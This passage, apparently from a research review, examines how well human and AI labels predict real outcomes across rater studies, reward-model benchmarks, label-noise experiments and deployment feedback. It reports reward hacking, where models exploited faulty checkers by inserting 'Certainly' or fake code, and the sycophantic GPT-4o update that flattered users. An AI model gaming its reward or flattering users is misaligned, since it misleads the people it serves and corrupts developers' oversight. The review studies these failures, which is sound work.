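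Time helped people less when they had already seen an AI's answer. In the same study, 106 freelancers read an answer from GPT-4 before doing their research. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. They finished with 73–74% accuracy, slightly below the 75% they would have reached by accepting every AI answer. Their research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people took support for any one of the AI's claims as support for its conclusion.

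Practice has a clearer benefit. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked online workers to use web searches to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual accuracy was 75.1% in the first round and 82.7% in a later round, after many of the workers had done similar tasks. The study's answer key came from careful human raters, so an error made by both the raters and the workers would count as a correct answer.

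Taking a majority vote, with between five and six ratings per sentence on average, raised accuracy only to 80.6%. Five raters with 75.1% accuracy and independent errors would have reached about 90%, so the workers evidently tended to make mistakes on the same sentences.

Expertise does not remove the problem, even where experts mostly agree. For *IMProofBench* (2025), mathematicians graded AI solutions to research-level problems. Pairs of graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the solution contained faulty logic. Some graders had marked a solution wrong because they didn't know that a theorem the AI cited was real. Such errors come from gaps in the expert's knowledge, so more time with the proof may not help unless they look up the theorem.

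Experts may also notice an error without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the correct ratings. If wrong and correct ratings were equally common, knowing whether an expert objected would provide 0.11 bits of information about whether a rating was wrong. But the experts changed their own ratings in only 21% of cases with a planted error, compared with 17% of cases without one. A team that stored only the final ratings would therefore lose most of what the experts had noticed.

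### Help from AI

A common proposal for difficult tasks is to let AI systems help the rater. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Experiments usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of both with 507 people and Claude Opus 4.5, on statements about unfamiliar technologies. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes a similar experiment on claims about COVID-19. The table also includes the help that Jain and colleagues and Recchia and colleagues gave their raters. The first four rows compare the same people before and after, and the last two compare separate groups.

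| Study | Help | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Jain and colleagues, hardest sentences | Search results and quotations | 69.3% | 73.3% |
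| Recchia and colleagues | Suggested research questions | 74% | 73% |

The 16-point gain from debate in the first row is statistically significant (p = 0.028) but easy to overrate. The percentages correspond to 92 people, so the final 57.6% has a margin of about ten points and is consistent with guessing. Carro and colleagues had also aimed for about half the participants to begin with a false belief about the topic, but this group started at only 41% accuracy, which left it more room to improve than the other group, which started at 51%. The two groups' final accuracies, 57.6% and 48.8%, do not differ significantly.

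The bit count doesn't show the improvement because it ignores direction. It fell from 0.022 bits for the first answers to 0.017 for the final ones, even though the direction changed from wrong to right.

Pooling votes helped more. When Carro and colleagues combined the votes of people who had read the same debate, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, or about 0.07 bits per group decision. Letting people discuss the debate first added nothing. Confidence predicted accuracy here, unlike among the Python programmers. Answers given with at least 85% confidence after reading a debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of all answers.

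Debate did not help the workers who checked Gemini's sentences. They could already search the web, so the two opposing arguments may have added little that they couldn't find themselves. Jain and colleagues tried nine forms of help on the 280 sentences where their AI checker had the lowest confidence. Only search results with quotations from the sources improved accuracy significantly (p = 0.023).

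The reason is that the effect of the AI's help depended on whether its own verdict on a sentence was right. When the AI was right, workers shown only the quotations were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for workers without help. When it was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%. Showing workers the AI's reasoning and verdict as well raised their accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unaided workers when it was wrong. The unaided figures average to about 67%, not the reported 69.3%, so the true gain from quotations when the AI was right may be less than eight points.

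How AI help is presented also affects accuracy in content moderation. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people reporting illegal content had to choose the legal provision that the content broke. Some got a conventional AI recommendation with an explanation, while others used "evaluative AI", which sets out evidence for and against the options. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people using evaluative AI chose the right provision 28 percentage points more often than those who got the conventional recommendation.

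*AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes mixed results for physicians. In one randomized trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning compared with the usual resources. In a later one, physicians using it scored higher on treatment decisions but took longer. A 2026 trial found that AI help improved diagnoses, though physicians with AI were not clearly better than AI alone. Similarly, Jain and colleagues note that OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model that points out bugs in code, outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than the model alone.

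Dividing the work between an AI and human workers can be more accurate than using either alone. Jain and colleagues' AI checker was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, well above the workers' accuracy. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the workers. Using the workers' majority vote for those sentences and the AI's answer for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and giving the workers quotations raised it to 91.3%.

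Some of that last gain may have come from practice, because the workers who saw quotations took part later and many had done the task before. In the final round, practiced workers without help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference to them, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than working alone (p = 0.004).

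## Training experiments: does label accuracy predict a better model?

People often collect labels on AI answers to train a model, in which case the outcome that matters is how good the trained model is. In RLHF, the labels are used to train a reward model, which is then used to train the final model, and each step can go wrong. The raters may pick the worse answer, the reward model may predict their choices badly, and training may produce answers unlike any the raters saw.

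Testing every reward model by training a language model with it is expensive, so developers usually check the reward model's accuracy instead. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer raters picked, and random guessing would get 50%.

Experiments have tested whether accuracy predicts success in two uses of a reward model. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, without changing the language model. In reinforcement learning, the scores are used to update the language model many times. The main experiments evaluate the results with automated tests or another reward model treated as the ground truth, rather than with human judges.

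### Comparing reward models by their results

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models, each with a different share of its training labels reversed. They used each model in turn as the standard and measured the accuracy of the other nine by how closely their rankings of answers matched the standard's. The outcome was the improvement from optimizing for one of those nine models, as a share of the improvement from optimizing for the standard directly.

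Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most with one right answer and three wrong ones. They had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers on tests of mathematics, coding and other skills, and used 17 in reinforcement learning. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) also trained with 17 reward models, and compared a machine-translated general benchmark with their own benchmark on ten cultures.

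*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The table gives the correlation between accuracy and the outcome, but the studies use different kinds of correlation.

| Study and measure of accuracy | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
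|---|---|---|
| Wen, Lou and colleagues, agreement with the stand-in judge | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Malik and colleagues, RewardBench 2 | 0.87 | Little relation above a moderate score |
| Zhang and colleagues, translated benchmark | Weak | Below 0.32 |
| Zhang and colleagues, cultural benchmark | Strong | Above 0.77 |
| Lai and colleagues, three benchmarks | Not tested | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Shang and colleagues, agreement with the stand-in judge | Not tested | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |

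A correlation of 0.75 is stronger than Wen, Lou and colleagues suggest when they call their correlations weak. Their better evidence against relying on accuracy is that reward models with similar accuracy led to quite different results. They also gave the most accurate reward model a score of 1 if it led to the best outcome, 1/2 if it led to the second best, and so on. The average score was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for reinforcement learning. Picking one of nine models at random would score 0.31 on average, so choosing by accuracy helps but often misses the best model.

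In the reinforcement learning runs by Malik and colleagues, the language model initially averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models built from the same starting model as the language model raised that average to about 60, although their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Some reward models built from a different starting model had top benchmark scores but often gave no improvement. Results also fell sharply when the reward model had been trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so the figures would not show a decline late in training.

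RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a reward model can pick a verified answer rather than one that raters liked. Its 0.87 figure therefore shows that recognizing correct answers helps to select them, but not that matching raters' choices would help as much.

### One failure that accuracy missed

Lai and colleagues trained the same language model with each of two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The language model's average test score rose from 53.9 to 59.1 with Qwen3-14B, but its performance collapsed with RRM-32B.

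Their explanation is that RRM-32B often made the right choice for a bad reason. In one example of this error, a reward model correctly preferred a kind reply to someone whose presentation had gone badly, but only because the reply had bullet points. RRM-32B's reasons didn't match a reference explanation in 37–62% of its correct choices, compared with 20–40% for Qwen3-14B. A score that required both the right choice and a matching reason correlated with the outcome at 0.92 to 0.96.

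The researchers devised that score themselves, and they used the same AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, to write the reference explanations and judge the matches. The low correlations for ordinary accuracy also depend heavily on RRM-32B. Across the other six reward models, whose full results Lai and colleagues publish, accuracy correlates with the outcome at 0.65 to 0.81. So accuracy ranked those six fairly well but did not predict that RRM-32B would ruin the language model.

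### Matching the test to the use

The two benchmarks in the multilingual study gave opposite results, probably because only one resembled the final task. Zhang and colleagues measured success on questions about local knowledge and customs, which their cultural benchmark also covers, while the translated benchmark tests general skills. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a similar but weaker pattern for answers tailored to individual users. Its benchmark had correlations of 0.26 and 0.37 with the outcomes, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two other benchmarks. These values are consistent with a comparison of only six reward models, which would be too few to establish a difference.

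Wen, Lou and colleagues split their prompts by subject. Accuracy on mathematics correlated at 0.61 with best-of-n results in mathematics, while accuracy on other subjects correlated at 0.24 to 0.34. In reinforcement learning, the correlation for mathematics was only 0.15, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt also changes how the model answers others.

The answers in the test matter as well as the prompts. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained one reward model entirely on answers from other language models. It was right on 76% of pairs of such answers, but on only 59% of pairs written by the language model it would be used to train. But Wen, Lou and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing on the language model's own answers. Their reward models differed only in how many labels were reversed at random, so the models'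 errors probably had little to do with which model wrote the answers.

### Why optimization finds the errors

A reward model can be accurate on typical pairs and still be wrong about the highest-scoring answers, which are the ones that selection and training favor. Over-optimization occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising but true quality stops improving or falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the standard way to study it, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces the raters and provides the labels used to train smaller reward models. Researchers can then track the gold score during training. Larger reward models and more labels reduce over-optimization but don't eliminate it.

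Some disappointment is unavoidable. Suppose the score is the true value plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Wen, Lou and colleagues solve the resulting equations numerically, but they simplify to

share of the gain in score that is real = cos²(π × error rate)

where the error rate is 1 minus the accuracy on random pairs. At 90% accuracy, about 90% of the gain is real. At 75% it is half, and at 60% it is a tenth. The true value still rises in all three cases.

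*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that over-optimization doesn't occur when errors are independent of the true value and very large errors are rare enough. It suggests that true value declines in practice because the errors are not independent of it.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyzes answers that are either right or wrong, assuming that each kind has normally distributed scores. Best-of-n improves at first and then gets worse as n grows if right answers score higher on average but wrong answers have more widely spread scores. Failing programs could have such a spread if some look terrible and others look unusually tidy.

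For example, suppose half of all answers are right. Right answers have an average score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Given one of each, the reward model scores the right one higher 71% of the time.

| Answers included | Share that are right |
|---|---|
| All | 50% |
| Score above 1 | 66% |
| Score above 2 | 64% |
| Score above 3 | 50% |
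| Score above 4 | 26% |

Only one answer in 44 scores above 3. The highest-scoring of four answers will rarely exceed 3 and will usually be right, but the highest-scoring of 200 will almost always exceed 3 and will be wrong more often than right. The 71% accuracy does not reflect this. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) likewise argues that the reward's faithfulness among the best answers is what counts.

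Information-bottleneck reward modeling is meant to limit over-optimization by making the reward model ignore irrelevant features. InfoRM, a 2024 method, compresses each answer into an internal summary. Training pushes the summary to keep information about which answer raters chose and to discard as much of the rest as possible. The method therefore measures information about labels, not outcomes, so if raters choose tidy code, the summary will keep information about tidiness.

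### The spread of scores

For best-of-n, only the order of the scores matters, so a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always the best one to use. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. In the simplest case analyzed by Shang and colleagues, each answer has its own adjustable weight, and training changes that weight at the rate

probability of the answer × (its score − the average score)

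If a reward model gives three likely programs scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the language model hardly changes, even if the order is perfect, because the scores are so close to their average. Razin and colleagues prove that as the variance of the scores shrinks, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Inattentive raters could cause low variance, because nearly even votes pull the fitted scores together.

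To test this, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with five reward models of differing quality, with the stand-in judge itself, and with a version of the judge that kept every ranking but moved the scores closer together. They first put all the scores on a common scale. The table shows three of the seven.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the language model's own answers | Variance of scores |
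|---|---|---|
| Trained on the language model's own answers | 66% | 0.63 |
| Trained on other models' answers | 59% | 0.31 |
| Judge with squeezed scores | 100% | 0.11 |

The squeezed judge improved the language model significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass through the prompts, score variance correlated at 0.83 with the true improvement, while accuracy on the language model's own answers correlated at −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

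The negative correlation for accuracy is largely due to the squeezed judge, which nobody would build in practice. The advantage of a wide spread was also temporary. With longer training, the improvement from imperfect reward models leveled off sooner and could reverse. A wide spread makes training faster whether or not the scores are right. In a separate test of four public reward models, training with the one that had the widest spread produced the largest gain in that model's own score but not the largest gain in the true score, because the model was inaccurate.

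The same formula implies that some errors do little harm. Mis-scoring an answer the model almost never writes has little effect, as does confusing two bad answers that both score below average. An error can even help. Suppose a model writes an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 50% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with true values of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average is −0.08, so training reinforces the mediocre answer about 40 times as strongly as the excellent one, and the model may get stuck on it. A rater who wrongly marked the mediocre answer as bad would speed up progress toward the excellent one.

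Shang and colleagues trained a model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier at the start, giving half a point for each could leave the model following only the easy one, while rewarding it only for following both could teach it both. They also tried an accuracy measure that ignores ranking errors among answers with below-average scores. This measure usually predicted results better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with those results was still below 0.4.

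### How much random label noise costs

Some experiments reverse labels on purpose to measure the effect on the trained model. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, did this for summaries and chat replies, treating a large reward model's judgments as correct. They trained the language model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the labeled choices without a separate reward model. They measured the win rate, the share of prompts on which the trained model's answer beat the original model's.

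*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) and *ROPO* (2024) report similar tests. The losses below are in percentage points of win rate per ten points of added noise.

| Experiment | Method | Range of noise | Loss per ten points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao, Alon and Metzler | DPO | Below 30% | Under 10 |
| Gao, Alon and Metzler | DPO | Above 40% | 20 to 30 |
| *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* | DPO | 10% to 30% | 1.7 |
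| *ROPO* | DPO | 0% to 20% | 7.2 |
| *ROPO* | Its own noise-resistant method | 0% to 20% | At most 1.2 |

How much a wrong label degrades the model varies by a factor of four even among the DPO figures below 30% noise. The loss is steep near 50% because randomly reversing a share ε of correct labels shrinks the average signal to 1 − 2ε of its original strength. Going from 10% to 20% noise removes a quarter of the remaining signal, but going from 40% to 45% removes half. Gao, Alon and Metzler still found a win rate above 50% with 45% noise, and cite estimates that 20–40% of the labels in real preference datasets are wrong.

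They tried three kinds of noise: uniform reversals, reversals that were more common for close pairs, and random errors in the judge's scores. At the same error rate, all three did similar damage, so they concluded that the rate of noise matters but the type doesn't. But none of the three favored a particular feature, such as length or tidiness, so the model had no systematic bias to exploit.

### Errors that a model can exploit

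For approvals and rejections, the effect of random errors follows from sensitivity and specificity. Suppose an approval earns a reward of 1 and a rejection earns 0. Then

average reward = (1 − specificity) + J × Y, where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

and Y is 1 if the program works and 0 if it fails. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, explain that training compares each answer with others for the same prompt. The constant cancels and J sets the strength of the signal. For the programmer, J is 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4. When J is zero the model learns nothing, and when it is negative training makes the model worse.

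A model can learn from rewards that each carry very little information. In one experiment in the survey, a model learned mathematics with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, so each reward carried at most 0.03 bits about whether an answer was right. Its accuracy still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when every reward was correct. But another model collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, even though J was still 0.4, so the formula does not guarantee that training will succeed.

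*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random errors with systematic ones by adding both to an automatic checker for arithmetic problems. Randomly accepting 20% of wrong answers or rejecting 50% of right ones mainly slowed learning. Rejecting right answers in one format also mainly slowed learning, because the model soon stopped using that format.

Accepting wrong answers that contained a particular word did lasting damage to the model. The final model solved 85.6% of problems when the checker was correct, 64.3% when it accepted any answer containing "Certainly", and 0.6% when it accepted any answer containing "python". With "Certainly", the model added the word and mostly kept doing the arithmetic, but training no longer rewarded it for improving. With "python", it wrote something that looked like code and made up the result. The damage could be total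 even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start of training.

These errors were artificial and were in a program's checks, not in human labels, but real reward models have similar weaknesses. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a language model trained with a small reward model tended to raise its score by writing longer answers. This happened much less with a reward model ten times the size.

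The Group A programmers, who approve tidy code, make this kind of error. They label 68% of programs correctly, which gives a J of 0.36. A rater with the same accuracy but random errors would keep that J throughout training. But once a model has learned to write only tidy code, Group A approves 95% of its programs whether they work or not, and J falls to zero.

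## Records from deployed assistants and moderated platforms

The training experiments mostly used automated tests or a stand-in judge to decide whether a model had improved. Companies that run AI assistants and online communities can also look at what happened to real people. An analyst links each label that someone gave in ordinary use, such as a thumbs-up or a ban, to a later event, such as whether the user finished a task or broke the rules again.

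These records cover real tasks, but few users leave a rating, and those who do differ from the rest. Ratings can predict success, but it's hard to establish what caused the success because nobody assigned good and bad answers to users at random. For example, people with easy tasks may succeed more often and also rate more generously. In an experiment, researchers avoid this problem by choosing at random which users get which answers.

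Missing ratings can make labels look far more informative than they are. Suppose an assistant solves the user's problem in 700 of 1,000 conversations, users rate 5% of the successes and 20% of the failures, and every rating is correct. This produces 35 thumbs up and 60 thumbs down. Among the rated conversations, the label removes all 0.95 bits of uncertainty about the outcome. Across all 1,000 conversations, feedback provides an average of only 0.13 bits, because the 905 unrated conversations have a 73% chance of success, close to the 70% base rate. A team that counted only the ratings would also conclude that the assistant usually fails.

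### Ratings and behavior on Alexa

In *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution*, Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues (2026) analyzed a year of records from an assistant that guided Alexa users in the United States through recipes and do-it-yourself tasks. They kept 30,000 conversations, leaving out very short ones and those that often strayed from the assistant's purpose. The assistant asked for a rating from 1 to 5 at the end, but users rated only 16.7% of conversations. Ratings clustered at 1 and 5, which suggests that people mostly responded when they felt strongly.

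Users who never started a task gave the assistant an average rating of 3.05, those who started one gave 3.84, and those who completed one gave 4.17. The relationship was weak, with a correlation of 0.26 between the rating and how far the user got through the task, but this was still the highest correlation among the 39 features that Ferreira and colleagues tested.

This record links one proxy for success to another, because a task counts as complete when the user reaches the last step in the conversation. Someone could tap through a whole recipe without cooking anything, and someone who only wanted an idea for dinner could leave satisfied without starting the recipe.

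Ferreira and colleagues also had three annotators read 100 of the rated conversations and score them from the user's point of view. When scores were reduced to positive or negative, the annotators agreed with each other 80% of the time (kappa 0.59) but with the users only 61% of the time (kappa 0.22). Ferreira and colleagues attribute the difference to stricter annotators, whose average score was 2.7 compared with 3.4 for users. But the sample had 20 conversations for each user rating, so the users' average in it was 3.0 and the gap was only 0.3 points. Strictness also can't explain why the annotators' and users' scores had a correlation of just 0.24, because a rater who is equally strict about everything still ranks the conversations in the same order. More likely, the transcripts leave out much of what determined the users' ratings, such as whether the instructions worked in the kitchen.

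### Success rates by rating

The most useful figure would be the share of conversations with each rating that succeeded. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports something close to this, using 100,000 randomly chosen conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from 2024 and another 100,000 that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An AI model sorted the conversations by type of work activity and judged whether the assistant had completed each user's task. Activities with a higher completion rate also had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings (correlation above 0.75).

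This correlation is between averages for whole activities, and it could be high even if a single thumbs-up revealed almost nothing about whether that conversation succeeded. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 60% of successes and 50% of failures. An activity with a success rate of s then has a thumbs-up share of 0.5 + 0.1s, so with enough ratings the correlation across activities is perfect. But when half of the conversations succeed, the correlation for individual conversations is only 0.1, and each rating carries 0.007 bits of information about success. Such ratings could help a company find the activities its assistant handles badly, but not the individual conversations that went wrong.

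The completion judgments are also uncertain. In a test on other chat data, agreement between the AI model and people had a kappa of 0.29 in one comparison and 0.12 in another. Agreement among people was also low, at 0.25. Tomlinson and colleagues still relied mainly on the AI's judgments because they worried that the conversations users choose to rate are unusual.

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) reports success rates by rating, but from an experiment with known answers instead of live users. AI agents handled customer-service requests for a shop and an airline while another AI model played the customer. Software then checked, mostly by fixed rules, whether the agent had done what the customer needed, for example by checking the final state of the booking database. Three people independently rated 150 of the conversations on a seven-point scale.

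Of the conversations that the panel rated 5 or higher, 57.5% had failed, compared with 57.3% of all 150, so knowing that the panel was satisfied told you almost nothing about the chance of failure. Ratings of clarity, respect and helpfulness were no more informative. The correlation between satisfaction and success was −0.15, with a margin of about 0.16, so a useful positive correlation is unlikely for conversations like these. The raters agreed well, with an alpha of 0.79, so they were reliably judging something other than success.

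When Bodhwani and colleagues deliberately weakened an agent, its success rate fell from 66% to 5%, but satisfaction scores hardly changed. Human raters gave one conversation that broke off mid-task 4.6 out of 7, the highest rating for any weakened version.

An AI judge did better when it could see the agent's actions as well as its words and was told to consider whether the agent had resolved the request. In a larger set of about 3,700 conversations, 40.2% failed overall, compared with 20.0% of those this judge accepted. Its verdicts carried about 0.08 bits of information about the outcome. A second AI judge, which saw only the conversation and rated how it would feel to a shopper, ranked successes no higher than failures on average. Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that a rater's access to evidence matters more than ability, though the two judges also had different instructions.

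*PersonaCUABench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that carry out tasks on websites for a variety of apparently simulated users, fits that conclusion. It compares ratings given when the agent delivers its reply with ratings given after the user has seen the resulting state of the site. In the first ratings, a successful task scored higher than a failed one 55–73% of the time, depending on the agent and counting ties as half. In the second, this rose to 69–82%. The share of failed tasks that users believed complete fell from 42–64% to 21–38%. Some of this improvement may come from a difference in tasks, because users gave a second rating only to tasks that changed a site. Even so, a company could easily ask for a rating after the user has had a chance to use the result.

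*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers varied how they presented an AI model to 162 people. It concludes that ratings reflected expectations more than performance.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down to the model's training. Together with other changes, including better use of memory and more recent data, this reward weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

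OpenAI then tested the model on a small number of users and got good results from their thumbs ratings, side-by-side comparisons and usage. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test designed to measure sycophancy, and it decided to trust the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

The user test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of label used in training. If people like flattery, a model trained on their approval will learn to flatter, and their approval in the test will rise too. The expert testers were a more independent check. However, they judged the model by feel, and some were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy.

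OpenAI's account describes an incident, not an experiment on thumbs ratings. The company changed several things at once, each of which had looked beneficial alone, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. It published no figures for the ratings, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much approval rose or how much of the sycophancy came from the new reward. Training the same update with and without that reward and comparing sycophancy in the two versions would show how much the reward contributed.

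OpenAI still considers the ratings useful because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". This can be true even if the lack of a thumbs-down is only weak evidence that an answer is good. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 answers are bad, and users give a thumbs-down to 30 of the bad answers and 10 of the good ones. An answer with a thumbs-down then has a 75% chance of being bad, while an answer without one has about a 7% chance, only slightly below the 10% for all answers. A developer could use such ratings to find failures worth investigating, but a model could learn to avoid a thumbs-down by making its bad answers more pleasant.

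OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A later rating can reflect consequences that the user couldn't have known about at first, but only if the user notices them and connects them with the answer.

### Ratings of advice that users may regret

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied users' ratings of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They looked for conversations that could weaken users' judgment and divided them into three kinds. In reality distortion, the assistant supports a doubtful belief, such as a user's theory that an organized group is stalking them. In value judgment distortion, it settles moral questions for the user, for example by declaring a partner toxic. In action distortion, it makes personal decisions for the user or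 writes messages that the user sends unchanged.

In a week of ordinary conversations in December 2025, Anthropic found severe potential for reality distortion in about one conversation in 1,300, for value judgment distortion in one in 2,100 and for action distortion in one in 6,000.

To study ratings, Sharma and colleagues used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. An AI model identified conversations with moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion, and conversations with signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user reporting that they had sent a message Claude wrote. The table compares the share of thumbs-up ratings in each of these groups with the share in all rated conversations.

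| Kind of distortion | Conversations with the potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Higher | Higher |
| Value judgment | Higher | Lower |
| Action | Higher | Lower |

The last two rows suggest that people like this kind of help until they experience the consequences. But part of the reversal comes from how the researchers identified these cases. The signs that a user had acted on advice often included regret, such as "I regretted it instantly", and someone who writes that is likely to give a thumbs-down. In those cases, the label and the evidence of harm both express the same regret. The study would also miss anyone who felt regret only after the conversation ended.

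The first row is harder to explain away, because users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in some cases acted on them by ending relationships or confronting people, still gave above-average ratings. A person who believes a false theory has no reason to report it as an error, so asking them for a rating a month later would help only if they had changed their mind by then.

The researchers saw only single conversations and couldn't check what happened in users' lives. They also don't know how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer, and people who ask an assistant to run their lives may rate it generously whatever it says. The pattern was similar across topics, so it is less likely to come from differences between topics such as coding and relationship advice.

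An experiment in the same paper compares answers to the same prompt, which removes differences between users. On 360 artificial prompts, a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred answers that took over the user's judgment. Sharma and colleagues chose prompts likely to produce such answers, so the result doesn't show how often the model prefers them in ordinary use.

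The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during the year. Sharma and colleagues can't identify the cause, but suggest that as AI models improve, users have fewer basic failures to complain about, so other conversations make up more of the feedback. Which conversations get rated can therefore change with the product. If a company's thumbs-up rate rises after a new release, the model may be better, or the ratings may come from different users and conversations.

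### Developers' estimates of time saved

Users also give labels when they estimate how much an AI tool helped them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, compared such estimates with how long tasks took in a randomized experiment by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from software projects they knew well. For nearly all of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. Developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took.

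Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce task time by 24%, and afterward they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer.

Time saved is hard to label accurately because each developer does a task under only one condition, and nobody observes how long it would have taken under the other. Researchers can compare averages over many randomly assigned tasks, but each developer completed only about 15 tasks of very different sizes, so their own experience was a poor guide.

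The 39-percentage-point gap between estimated and measured change is a bias in the average estimate, which recalibration could remove. The estimates would still be informative if the developers who reported the largest savings were the ones AI slowed least. With only 16 developers, though, a correlation would need to be about 0.5 to be statistically significant.

In August 2025, METR started a second experiment with newer AI tools, using ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In its February update, METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the original developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out a small slowdown.

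METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the real savings were probably larger. More developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Tasks were still randomly assigned to the two conditions, but developers' beliefs about AI now affected which tasks entered the experiment. Some developers also worked on other things while an AI agent was running, which made their hours harder to count.

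In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers that collected labels but did not measure outcomes. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Three questions about the value of their work gave lower medians, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR thinks value is closer to what matters, because AI can make people very fast at things that weren't worth doing before. It also suspects exaggeration. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions, and METR concluded that the two whose public work it could examine had overstated the gain. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier experiment, reported the smallest gains of any group, though they may also do different work.

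METR's studies also allow a rough comparison of what people say with what they choose. In the survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. In the experiment, some developers turned down paid work on their own projects to avoid working without AI. Both suggest that people value the tools highly, but neither measures speed. One of the original developers hesitated to return, saying "I really like using AI!" People can like a tool because it makes work less tiring, even when it doesn't save time.

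### Appeals against bans on Reddit

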